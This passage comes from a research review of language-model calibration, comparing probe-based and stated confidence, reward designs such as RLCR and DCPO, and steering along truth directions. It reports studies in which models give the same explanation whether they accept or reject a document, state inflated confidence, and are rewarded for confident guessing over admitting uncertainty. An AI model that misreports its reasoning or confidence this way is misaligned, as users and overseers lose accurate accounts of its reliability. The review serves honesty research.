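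| Qwen3 size | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Accuracy off | Accuracy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 24.7% | 31.6% |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 61.2% | 65.1% |

Some of these changes may be random variation between two attempts. But the traces in which the model abandoned a right answer often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that reasoning led it to reject facts it could recall only weakly. For these questions, the direct answer better reflects what the model has stored.

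Performance with and without thinking is harder to compare in mathematics, because a model can still write out its steps when thinking is turned off. In Wang and Zhu's tests, Qwen3-32B wrote about 700 tokens per problem with thinking off and 2,900 with it on, and was right more often with it off (91% against 82%).

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared models with thinking on and off when a document contradicts what they have learned. He asked eight model versions 200 factual questions and showed them a document with a false answer. He tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both modes. He varied the instructions so that the same model sometimes accepted the document and sometimes rejected it, then compared the explanations it gave the user in the two cases.

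Explanations for opposite answers were almost as similar as explanations for the same answer, scoring 0.784 and 0.817, while unrelated explanations scored 0.14. In one case, Claude was shown a document that called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. It accepted this claim once and rejected it once, and both times it gave the same facts about his comets and guitar teaching. Turning thinking on did not clearly make either model's explanations more sensitive to its decision. Gemini's private reasoning differed more between opposite answers than its explanations did, but Claude's did not. This comparison covered only 13 pairs for Gemini and 7 for Claude.

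The reasoning may have mattered even where the similarity score is high, since one sentence about whom to trust can reverse a conclusion and barely change the score. Jeripity Venkata's study also found only one confirmed case, among 2,263 answers that followed the document, in which the reasoning had rejected it. Li and colleagues report a much higher figure, 50%, but it covers only correct answers that turned wrong under pressure. About two thirds of the 2,263 answers came from prompts that told the model to use only the document, where there was little to make the answer differ from the reasoning.

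## Confidence at each stage: probes against stated confidence

The earlier sections mostly compare which answers hidden states and outputs favour. Outputs also express varying degrees of confidence, which can be far too high for a wrong answer. The usual standard is calibration, which requires that 70% of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.7 be correct, and likewise at every other level.

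### Three measures of confidence

Studies use the word "confidence" for three numbers. The first is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer tokens. It is easy to interpret for a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer. In free text, the model splits the probability among phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so researchers often sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the share of answers in the largest group. The second, verbalized confidence, is a figure that the model writes next to its answer, such as 85 out of 100. The third is a probe's estimate, from the model's hidden states, of the probability that the answer is correct.

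Expected calibration error (ECE) applies to all three. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and weight the differences by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for ten answers and six are right, that bin has an error of 0.3. If it also states 0.6 for thirty answers and eighteen are right, the second bin has no error, and the ECE is 10/40 × 0.3, or 0.075.

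A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. If it instead states 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is about 0.4. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can lower the ECE but can't change the AUROC. The Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)² with an outcome of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of right and wrong answers.

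### Base and chat models

The first findings on this question came from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) and from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). They found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that preference tuning damaged this calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the damage as a collapse of the output distribution, in which a tuned model puts too much probability on a few outputs.

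The pattern still holds in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the changed weights rather than the format. The format matters partly because it marks who gave each answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user provides it.

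Tuned models' answers also depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* gave Llama 2 several paraphrases of each question and measured how much of the variation in its answers came from the paraphrasing. This share was consistently larger in the chat model than in the base model.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They sampled answers and grouped them by meaning, using base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They asked the models for a single word, a full sentence or a chain of thought. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote a chain of thought. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in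 any of the three styles.

Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 6/7, and that of all other answers by 4/3, would lower the average loss by

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.03 bits

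per question. Pretraining rewards any such improvement, so a model should have made the easy ones already. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this type left. That pretraining actually finds the improvements is a conjecture, which they support with weaker theorems and the experiments.

A model can make the correction only if it can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city but not when it takes several steps of working, which would explain why a chain of thought breaks calibration even without any post-training. Reinforcement learning also breaks calibration, because the model no longer minimises the prediction loss.

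The theory only requires a base model to predict which answers it is likely to write, not which are true. Its confidence in an answer should match how often texts give that answer. Where most writers repeat a misconception, a model perfectly calibrated to those texts will be overconfident when researchers check its answers against the facts.

It is unclear how post-training changes confidence inside the model. One candidate mechanism was a group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, that affect confidence and little else. Each neuron in the layer adds a multiple of its own weight vector to the hidden state. An entropy neuron's weight vector is long, but it raises or lowers all the logits by about the same amount, so it hardly affects which token ranks first. It also lengthens the hidden state, and layer normalization then divides by the greater length, which shrinks the differences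 between logits and spreads the probability more evenly across tokens.

Du and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in the last layer of base and post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families. From the quarter of neurons with the longest weight vectors, they selected the ten with the most even effect on the logits. Base and post-trained models largely shared the same ten, with very similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights, not their activity. Entropy neurons could still explain the difference if they respond less strongly after post-training and so make the model more confident.

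### What a reward for correctness does

The basic RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a confident wrong guess gets the same reward as declining to answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so always guessing maximizes the model's expected reward.

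Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the reward also raises confidence. The average reward on a question equals the total probability of all correct responses, and they claim that maximising it puts a probability of 1 on a single response. Their proof shows only that this is one way to maximise the reward, since spreading the probability over several correct responses earns just as much. But every way of maximising it leaves no probability on wrong responses. Training therefore removes signs of doubt from the output distribution, and this may carry over to questions the model cannot answer.

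Whether RLVR makes calibration worse in practice depends on the test. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) and Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with a correctness reward and measured its verbalized confidence. The table gives results before and after this training. Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so the "before" results are not from a base model. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

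| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues, general reasoning | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
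| Fan and colleagues, code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.87 → 0.76 |

ECE fell in four of the five rows because accuracy rose towards confidence, which was already very high. ECE rose only on general reasoning, which was not part of the training. Accuracy there fell slightly while confidence increased.

Ma and colleagues recognise that ECE can fall for this trivial reason, so they also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For confidence based on token probabilities, the positive error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. These figures don't fit the formula they give, because it makes the positive error a part of ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. They probably divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident,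 but there may have been fewer of them.

The evidence on ranking is also mixed. The AUROC of verbalized confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532 in their tests, barely better than guessing, but it rose from 0.644 to 0.775 in Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests.

Across the studies, models' stated confidence hardly varies. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo-3 7B before any further training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the figures clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

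### Probe estimates and stated figures

Hidden states contain better information about correctness than these figures suggest. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on factual questions answered by two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They used 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA to train a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token before the answer, after the chain of thought. They then applied the probe unchanged to three other datasets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

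| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated figure | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's stated confidence is less well calibrated on harder questions because it stays high while accuracy drops. The probe's estimate falls with accuracy. The probability of the answer tokens was the worst calibrated of the three measures, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.251 on TriviaQA and an average of 0.695 on the other datasets. This is probably because the model has already named its answer in the chain of thought and is almost certain to repeat it.

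Xi and colleagues cite a finding by Kumaran (2026) that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This may explain why stated confidence is such a poor guide to correctness. It suggests that stated confidence measures something close to assertability, the model's tendency to put an answer forward.

When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time, no better than ranking the answers by how often they came up. The probe mostly detects whether the model is generally accurate on a question's subject. This is enough for good calibration, but it would not show hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the probe to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

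A probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on questions about the future, where correctness depends on later events rather than on what people accepted at the time. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with RLVR to make forecasts from news articles. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.93, and 44% when it stated 0.75. Over 3,020 forecasts, the ECE was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

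The AUROC was almost the same for the stated confidence (0.758) and the probe (0.756). The probe was therefore no better than the model's stated confidence at identifying which forecasts would be wrong, only better calibrated. Both may depend heavily on whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right in 86% to 94% of cases when they did and in 26% to 33% when they did not, and probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began to reason.

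Calibration also depended on the type of probe. Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues got better results from a covariance probe, which uses how features of the hidden states vary together across tokens. The gain was larger for two general-purpose models. The probe's ECE was 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air. The probe also ranked forecasts better in GLM-4.5-Air.

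Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32B version of the forecaster answer without a chain of thought. Its stated confidence was almost the same as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. They gave the model arithmetic problems with several steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one to it or multiplying it by ten. A probe detected the altered problems with an AUROC of about 0.99 in both modes, but turning thinking on lowered the model's accuracy on these problems from 27.9% to 1.2%.

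The paper concludes that a chain of thought widens the gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. The accuracy figures are doubtful evidence for this, because accuracy on the unaltered problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%. Reasoning rarely makes a model that much worse at arithmetic, so something in the setup, perhaps a limit on output length, may have prevented usable answers.

The probe in that study detects whether the context contains an error, rather than measuring confidence. When Goel and colleagues used it to predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance, in all five model variants they tested. Stated confidence was no more useful. When the models had to give a score, they used only the two extremes of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

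### How much the labels explain

Probes are trained on correctness labels and stated confidence usually is not, so the comparison favours the probe. A fairer test would use the same labels to adjust the stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. If a model were right 60% of the time when it stated 0.9, the curve would replace 0.9 with 0.6. Fitting the curve on TriviaQA lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. On questions like the training questions, training on correctness labels therefore explains all of the probe's calibration advantage over stated confidence.

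Labels explain less of the difference on the other datasets, where the same curve lowered the average ECE from 0.542 to 0.274, while the probe averaged 0.056. Labels therefore account for a little over half of the difference, and hidden states for most of the rest. A classifier trained with the labels but only on surface features, such as reasoning length and number of hesitations, was well calibrated on TriviaQA (ECE 0.042) but poorly calibrated elsewhere (0.332). The probe also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions, an improvement that no recalibration of stated confidence could achieve.

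By this standard, the forecasting result is weak evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the stated confidence. The two AUROCs were equal, so recalibrating the stated confidence with a fitted curve would probably have removed most of the difference in ECE. Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence in mathematics, using a Qwen3-8B model that had already learned to state its confidence. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe on unfamiliar competition problems (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best output score.

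A probe's calibration can also fail to transfer from one subject to another. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

### Rewards that score confidence

The most direct remedy is to pay a model for honest confidence during reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR. The model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

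R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as p² − (c − p)². The model does best by stating c = p, and p² still grows with p, so it also gains by being right more often. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.27.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. In an overconfident model, high-confidence responses are still more likely to be correct than others, so making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their alternative, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens of the confidence figure. The target for that figure combines the answer's correctness with the model's success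 rate on the question.

The three studies of Qwen3-8B all tested both methods in mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE.

| Reward | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4%, 0.372 | 64.2%, 0.315 | 70.6%, 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 68.2%, 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 64.7%, 0.122 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

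RLCR improved calibration in every study, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 points on average and by 7.2 points on one set of competition problems (AIME 2024). In those by Wang and colleagues, it didn't lower accuracy. DCPO maintained accuracy throughout, but in the tests by Fan and colleagues it produced no better calibration than a plain correctness reward. All three studies started from the same model, so training settings and test problems must matter a great deal.

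RLCR and DCPO lower ECE about as much outside mathematics as within it, or more, but ECE is higher outside mathematics both with and without them. On general reasoning, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.515 for the correctness reward, 0.312 for RLCR and 0.324 for DCPO.

They trace the remaining error to the narrow range of confidence values that models start with. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the values a model states, in proportion to how often it states them. If a model says 0.3 once in a thousand answers, rewarding that value has almost no effect. After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy differed by 39.1 points between an easy and a hard benchmark, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7 points.

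The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer is assigned a confidence figure halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's score of 0 or 1. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its right answers get 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, so the average across all its answers is still 0.2. The training set has the same number of examples for each confidence figure. With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. The fine-tuning alone was less effective. It lowered ECE on general reasoning, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

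### Separate readouts and probe scores

Part of the gap between stated confidence and better measures arises in the last step from logits to words, as it did when Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question. When a model writes "0.9", it samples that figure from a distribution over digits, and the rest of the distribution is lost. Fan and colleagues replaced the sampled figure with the average over the digit distribution, without retraining. For the model trained on correctness alone, this raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, though ECE barely changed (0.199 to 0.192).

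Their method, CREDO, avoids the sampling. It reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and computes confidence from their logits at a fixed point after the answer:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

Because c is not sampled, training can reduce its error directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better value. In one mathematics run, CREDO reached an ECE of 0.094 and an accuracy of 75.3%, both better than any entry in the third column of the table above. After training only on code, models had an average ECE of 0.117 in mathematics. However, an application needs access to the model's token probabilities, because the confidence never appears in the text.

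Xi and colleagues instead used their probe to teach the model what confidence to state. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions with a chain of thought and a confidence figure, and the researchers replaced each figure with the probe's score. In one example, the model wrongly named York rather than Glasgow as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The researchers changed the figure to 66. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited answers.

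This training lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on the unedited answers lowered ECE only to 0.522 on the other datasets, so nearly all of the gain came from the probe's scores. Accuracy rose slightly. The model doesn't need a probe after training, but building the training data requires access to the hidden states and a new probe for each model.

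Xi and colleagues also trained a model with the same procedure but used the original model's actual success rate on each question as the label instead of the probe's score. The success rate is a more accurate label, yet this model's ECE on the other datasets was 0.227, twice that of the model trained on probe scores. They think this is probably because the probe's scores depend only on what the hidden states encode, so a model can learn to reproduce them on new questions. The success rate also varies for reasons that the hidden states do not encode, and the model can only memorise that variation.

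Training a model on a probe's scores cannot help it detect errors for which its hidden states show no sign of uncertainty. In a multiple-choice version of the study, Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence measures stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe averaged 0.67, and the model trained on its scores did not detect these errors either.

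## Steering along truth directions at each stage

A probe can show that hidden states carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by pushing the hidden states along a truth direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. If it doesn't, the model may not use what the probe found. A change in the output is harder to interpret, because a strong enough push can alter the output in ways that would never occur in normal use.

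### The operation and its choices

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α the strength. A positive α pushes towards "true" and a negative one towards "false". The model then computes all later layers from h′.

Researchers usually compute the direction as the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements. Most studies steer at middle layers, because early layers have barely begun to combine the words into a statement and the next-word prediction is largely fixed by the last layers. Researchers can apply the steering at one position, such as the end of the statement, or at every token the model generates.

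Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers individual attention heads. Each transformer layer contains many heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and each produce a vector. The method fits a probe to every head and selects the heads whose probes best separate truthful from untruthful answers. It then adds a difference-of-means vector to the output of those heads each time the model writes a token.

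The results depend heavily on steering strength. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 48 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without steering, the model gave the best answer a higher probability than any false answer on 28.5% of TruthfulQA questions. This figure rose to 35.2% at a strength of 10 but fell to 21.9% at 30. Steering all 1,024 heads reduced it to 17.8%. Steering may therefore fail because the strength or the choice of heads is wrong, even if the direction is good.

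### Verdicts on single statements

Marks and Tegmark ran the classic steering test on two Llama 2 models. They gave each model two labelled examples and a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, then asked whether the new statement was true or false. They steered at the end of that statement, where they had found evidence of a truth signal in an earlier swapping experiment. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. Most directions came from statements about other subjects, such as cities, so they also tested whether a direction works beyond its own topic.

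Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Write D⁻ for its average over false statements, D⁺ for its average over true ones, and D* for its average over false statements after steering. The effect is

(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it made the model label false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements. The same formula, with true and false swapped, measures steering from true to false. The table shows both effects for LLaMA-2-13B, with false to true first.

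| Text used to fit the direction | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |

The difference of means steered better in every row, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but weakened the steering. A probe's accuracy is thus a poor guide to how much its direction influences the verdict, at least in this model. In the 70B model, the logistic regression directions worked much better. Those fitted to true and false statements all had effects of at least 0.54 from false to true and 0.96 from true to false.

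The bottom row of the table makes it hard to claim that these experiments isolate truth. The direction in that row came from text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. As a probe for truth, it did worse than chance on some kinds of statement, but steering along it moved the verdicts more than halfway. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also probable ones (correlation 0.95). Steering towards "probable" may therefore have much the same effect as steering towards "true". Truth directions derived from statements about cities worked better than this one, so probability is unlikely to explain all of their effect, but it could explain some of it.

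### Repairing errors during pretraining

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B. In their recall test, the model has to recall which task the prompt assigned to a named entity. A probe predicts the task from the model's hidden state. If the prediction differs from the model's answer, they add a vector half as long as the hidden state, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's. Otherwise they change nothing. The procedure never uses the correct answer.

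This steering corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end. Steering along a wrong direction of the same length corrected only 7.7% at the end, so the effect depended on the choice of direction. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of errors corrected rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

This rise may have occurred because the probe became better at identifying the correct task or because the model became more responsive to steering towards it. To tell these causes apart, Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered the model towards the correct task, which they call the oracle target, and, separately, along a random direction. The table shows how many errors each method corrected in Pythia-1.4B.

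| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's task | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, pushing the model towards the correct task already repaired 80% of errors, so the model responded strongly to steering long before probe-guided steering worked well. But the totals don't show how much of the later improvement in probe-guided steering came from the probe picking the correct task more often. The two interventions are identical when the probe is right, so their results can differ only on errors where it was wrong. At step 8,000, pushing towards the correct task repaired 183 more of the 298 errors than probe-guided steering did, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the errors. The saved files don't record which errors the probe got wrong, or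 how often steering succeeded when the probe was right.

Another set of trials in the same paper allows a rough estimate of how much better targets contributed. The probe identified the correct task on 23% of errors at step 8,000 and on 83% at the end. If steering towards a correct target works as often as it did in the table, and steering towards a wrong one never works, probe-guided steering should have repaired 18% and 74% of errors. It repaired 19% and 64%. Better targets could therefore explain all of the rise after step 8,000, but not the earlier change, when the success rate for the correct target went from 3% to 80%. Ravulapalli and Chadha chose a new layer for each checkpoint, however, which may account for some of that jump. In the 6.9B model, the success rate for the correct target kept rising, from 13% to 46% and then 87%, so better targets explain less of the rise there.

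Counting only repaired errors also leaves out any right answers that steering made wrong. At step 8,000, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on all 400 trials from 25.5% to 23.8%. Since it repaired 56 errors, it must have made about 63 of the 102 right answers wrong. By the end of pretraining, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and made only about two right answers wrong. The larger model improved less, from 32.1% to 59.7%, partly because steering still made about 26 of its 86 right answers wrong.

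### The base model's direction in chat models

Probes fitted to a base model usually still detect truth in the chat models made from it. Du and colleagues tested whether the same directions also steer those models. They added or subtracted a truth direction in layers 8 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and its SFT and Instruct versions while each model labelled a statement as TRUE or FALSE. As with the probes, they tested each direction on a set of statements they had not used to fit it.

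For false statements, their measure of the effect is

(D* − D⁻) / (1 − D⁻)

with D* and D⁻ defined as before. Suppose that D averages −0.8 on false statements and that steering raises it to +0.7. The change is 1.5 out of a possible 1.8, which gives an effect of 0.83. For true statements, the formula has −1 in place of 1. Marks and Tegmark compare steered statements with real true ones, whereas this measure compares them with complete certainty. If D averaged +0.7 on real true statements, the same change would count as an effect of 1 by their measure, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

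| Test statements | Base model, own direction | SFT model, own direction | SFT model, base direction | Instruct model, own direction | Instruct model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction steered the chat models as well as their own directions did. Across all six test sets, it had a slightly larger effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. This pattern is too regular to be chance, but it may only mean that the base model's vector is slightly longer. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, and a longer vector has a larger effect. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and its Instruct version.

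Together with the probe results, this is good evidence that post-training leaves the mechanism for judging simple statements mostly in place. The base model's refusal direction had little effect in the Instruct model, so directions do not always transfer. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from truth and how much from the word "TRUE". According to the main text, the prompts used to fit the direction contained labelled examples, so the hidden states would already have encoded the upcoming verdict. According to the appendix, the prompts were bare statements, which would make this less of a concern.

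In a different test of chat models, steering along a difference-of-means direction switched nearly every answer from true to false or from false to true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) used claims about politics, science, film plots and other subjects, with or without a relevant passage of text. The prompt told the model whether to support or refute the claim, and the researchers labelled its answer true or false accordingly.

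In Mistral-Nemo-12B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, this steering switched at least 98% of answers in every test except one on Llama, where it switched only 71%. Results for Qwen3-4B were much less consistent. Steering switched every answer on one set of claims but only 57% on another. On that second set, it switched only 11% when the prompt included a passage that contradicted what models have usually learned.

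These results are best cases because Adarsh and colleagues report the layer and strength that switched the most answers in each test. Llama needed a strength of 10 to 15, while Qwen did best at 40 to 50, so using a single strength for all four models would have given very different results. The direction may also partly represent the answer's wording. In a set of mostly false claims, "No" is usually the true answer, so a vector from false answers to true ones would also point from "Yes" to "No".

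### From verdicts to better answers

Steering a model towards "true" makes it more likely to label every statement true, including the false ones, so it corrects some errors and causes others. Switching verdicts this way doesn't make the model more truthful. When the model answers an open question, there is no statement to relabel, and steering can help only if it makes the right answer more likely relative to the alternatives. One fixed vector can do this only if it affects right and wrong answers differently.

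Ying and colleagues tested this with an 8B Llama model and about 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, for example another person's name, and measured

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering at layer 15. They compared a domain-general direction, which reads every kind of truth in their data, with domain-specific ones, which read only one kind.

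On average, the domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, making the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The domain-general direction, which tracks truth most widely, lowered the difference by 0.07, making the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction mixes variation in factual truth with variation in sycophancy, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more on these questions. They also suggest that only the narrower directions may influence the output.

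Du and colleagues fitted one direction to plain factual statements from several subjects, and it steered verdicts on new subjects well. Ying and colleagues' general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies. The two results are compatible if a direction can be general across factual topics but stop being useful for steering when it has to cover other kinds of honesty. The studies also measured different things, since Du and colleagues looked at verdicts and Ying and colleagues looked at preferences between two answers.

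Even the helpful directions had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The effect was largest, about 0.10, when the model was already most confident in the right answer. The effect came from making the wrong answer less likely, while the probability of the right one stayed the same. In this experiment, steering mostly reinforced answers that the model already favoured and did not recover hidden ones.

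Zhan and colleagues had more success on TruthfulQA, but only after changing how they selected the attention heads. They replaced the linear probes with a small autoencoder for each head, which compresses the head's output into a short series of codes. They ranked heads by how well these codes separate truthful from untruthful answers, and steered the higher-ranked heads more strongly. They still computed the steering vectors as differences of means. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the best answer.

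| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | New selection of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |

The original method helped both Llama 2 models but hurt the three newer ones. Zhan and colleagues attribute the harm to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. This design doesn't make steering impossible, since the same kind of vector helped once they selected other heads. Steering too strongly may also have contributed to the harm, as it did in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

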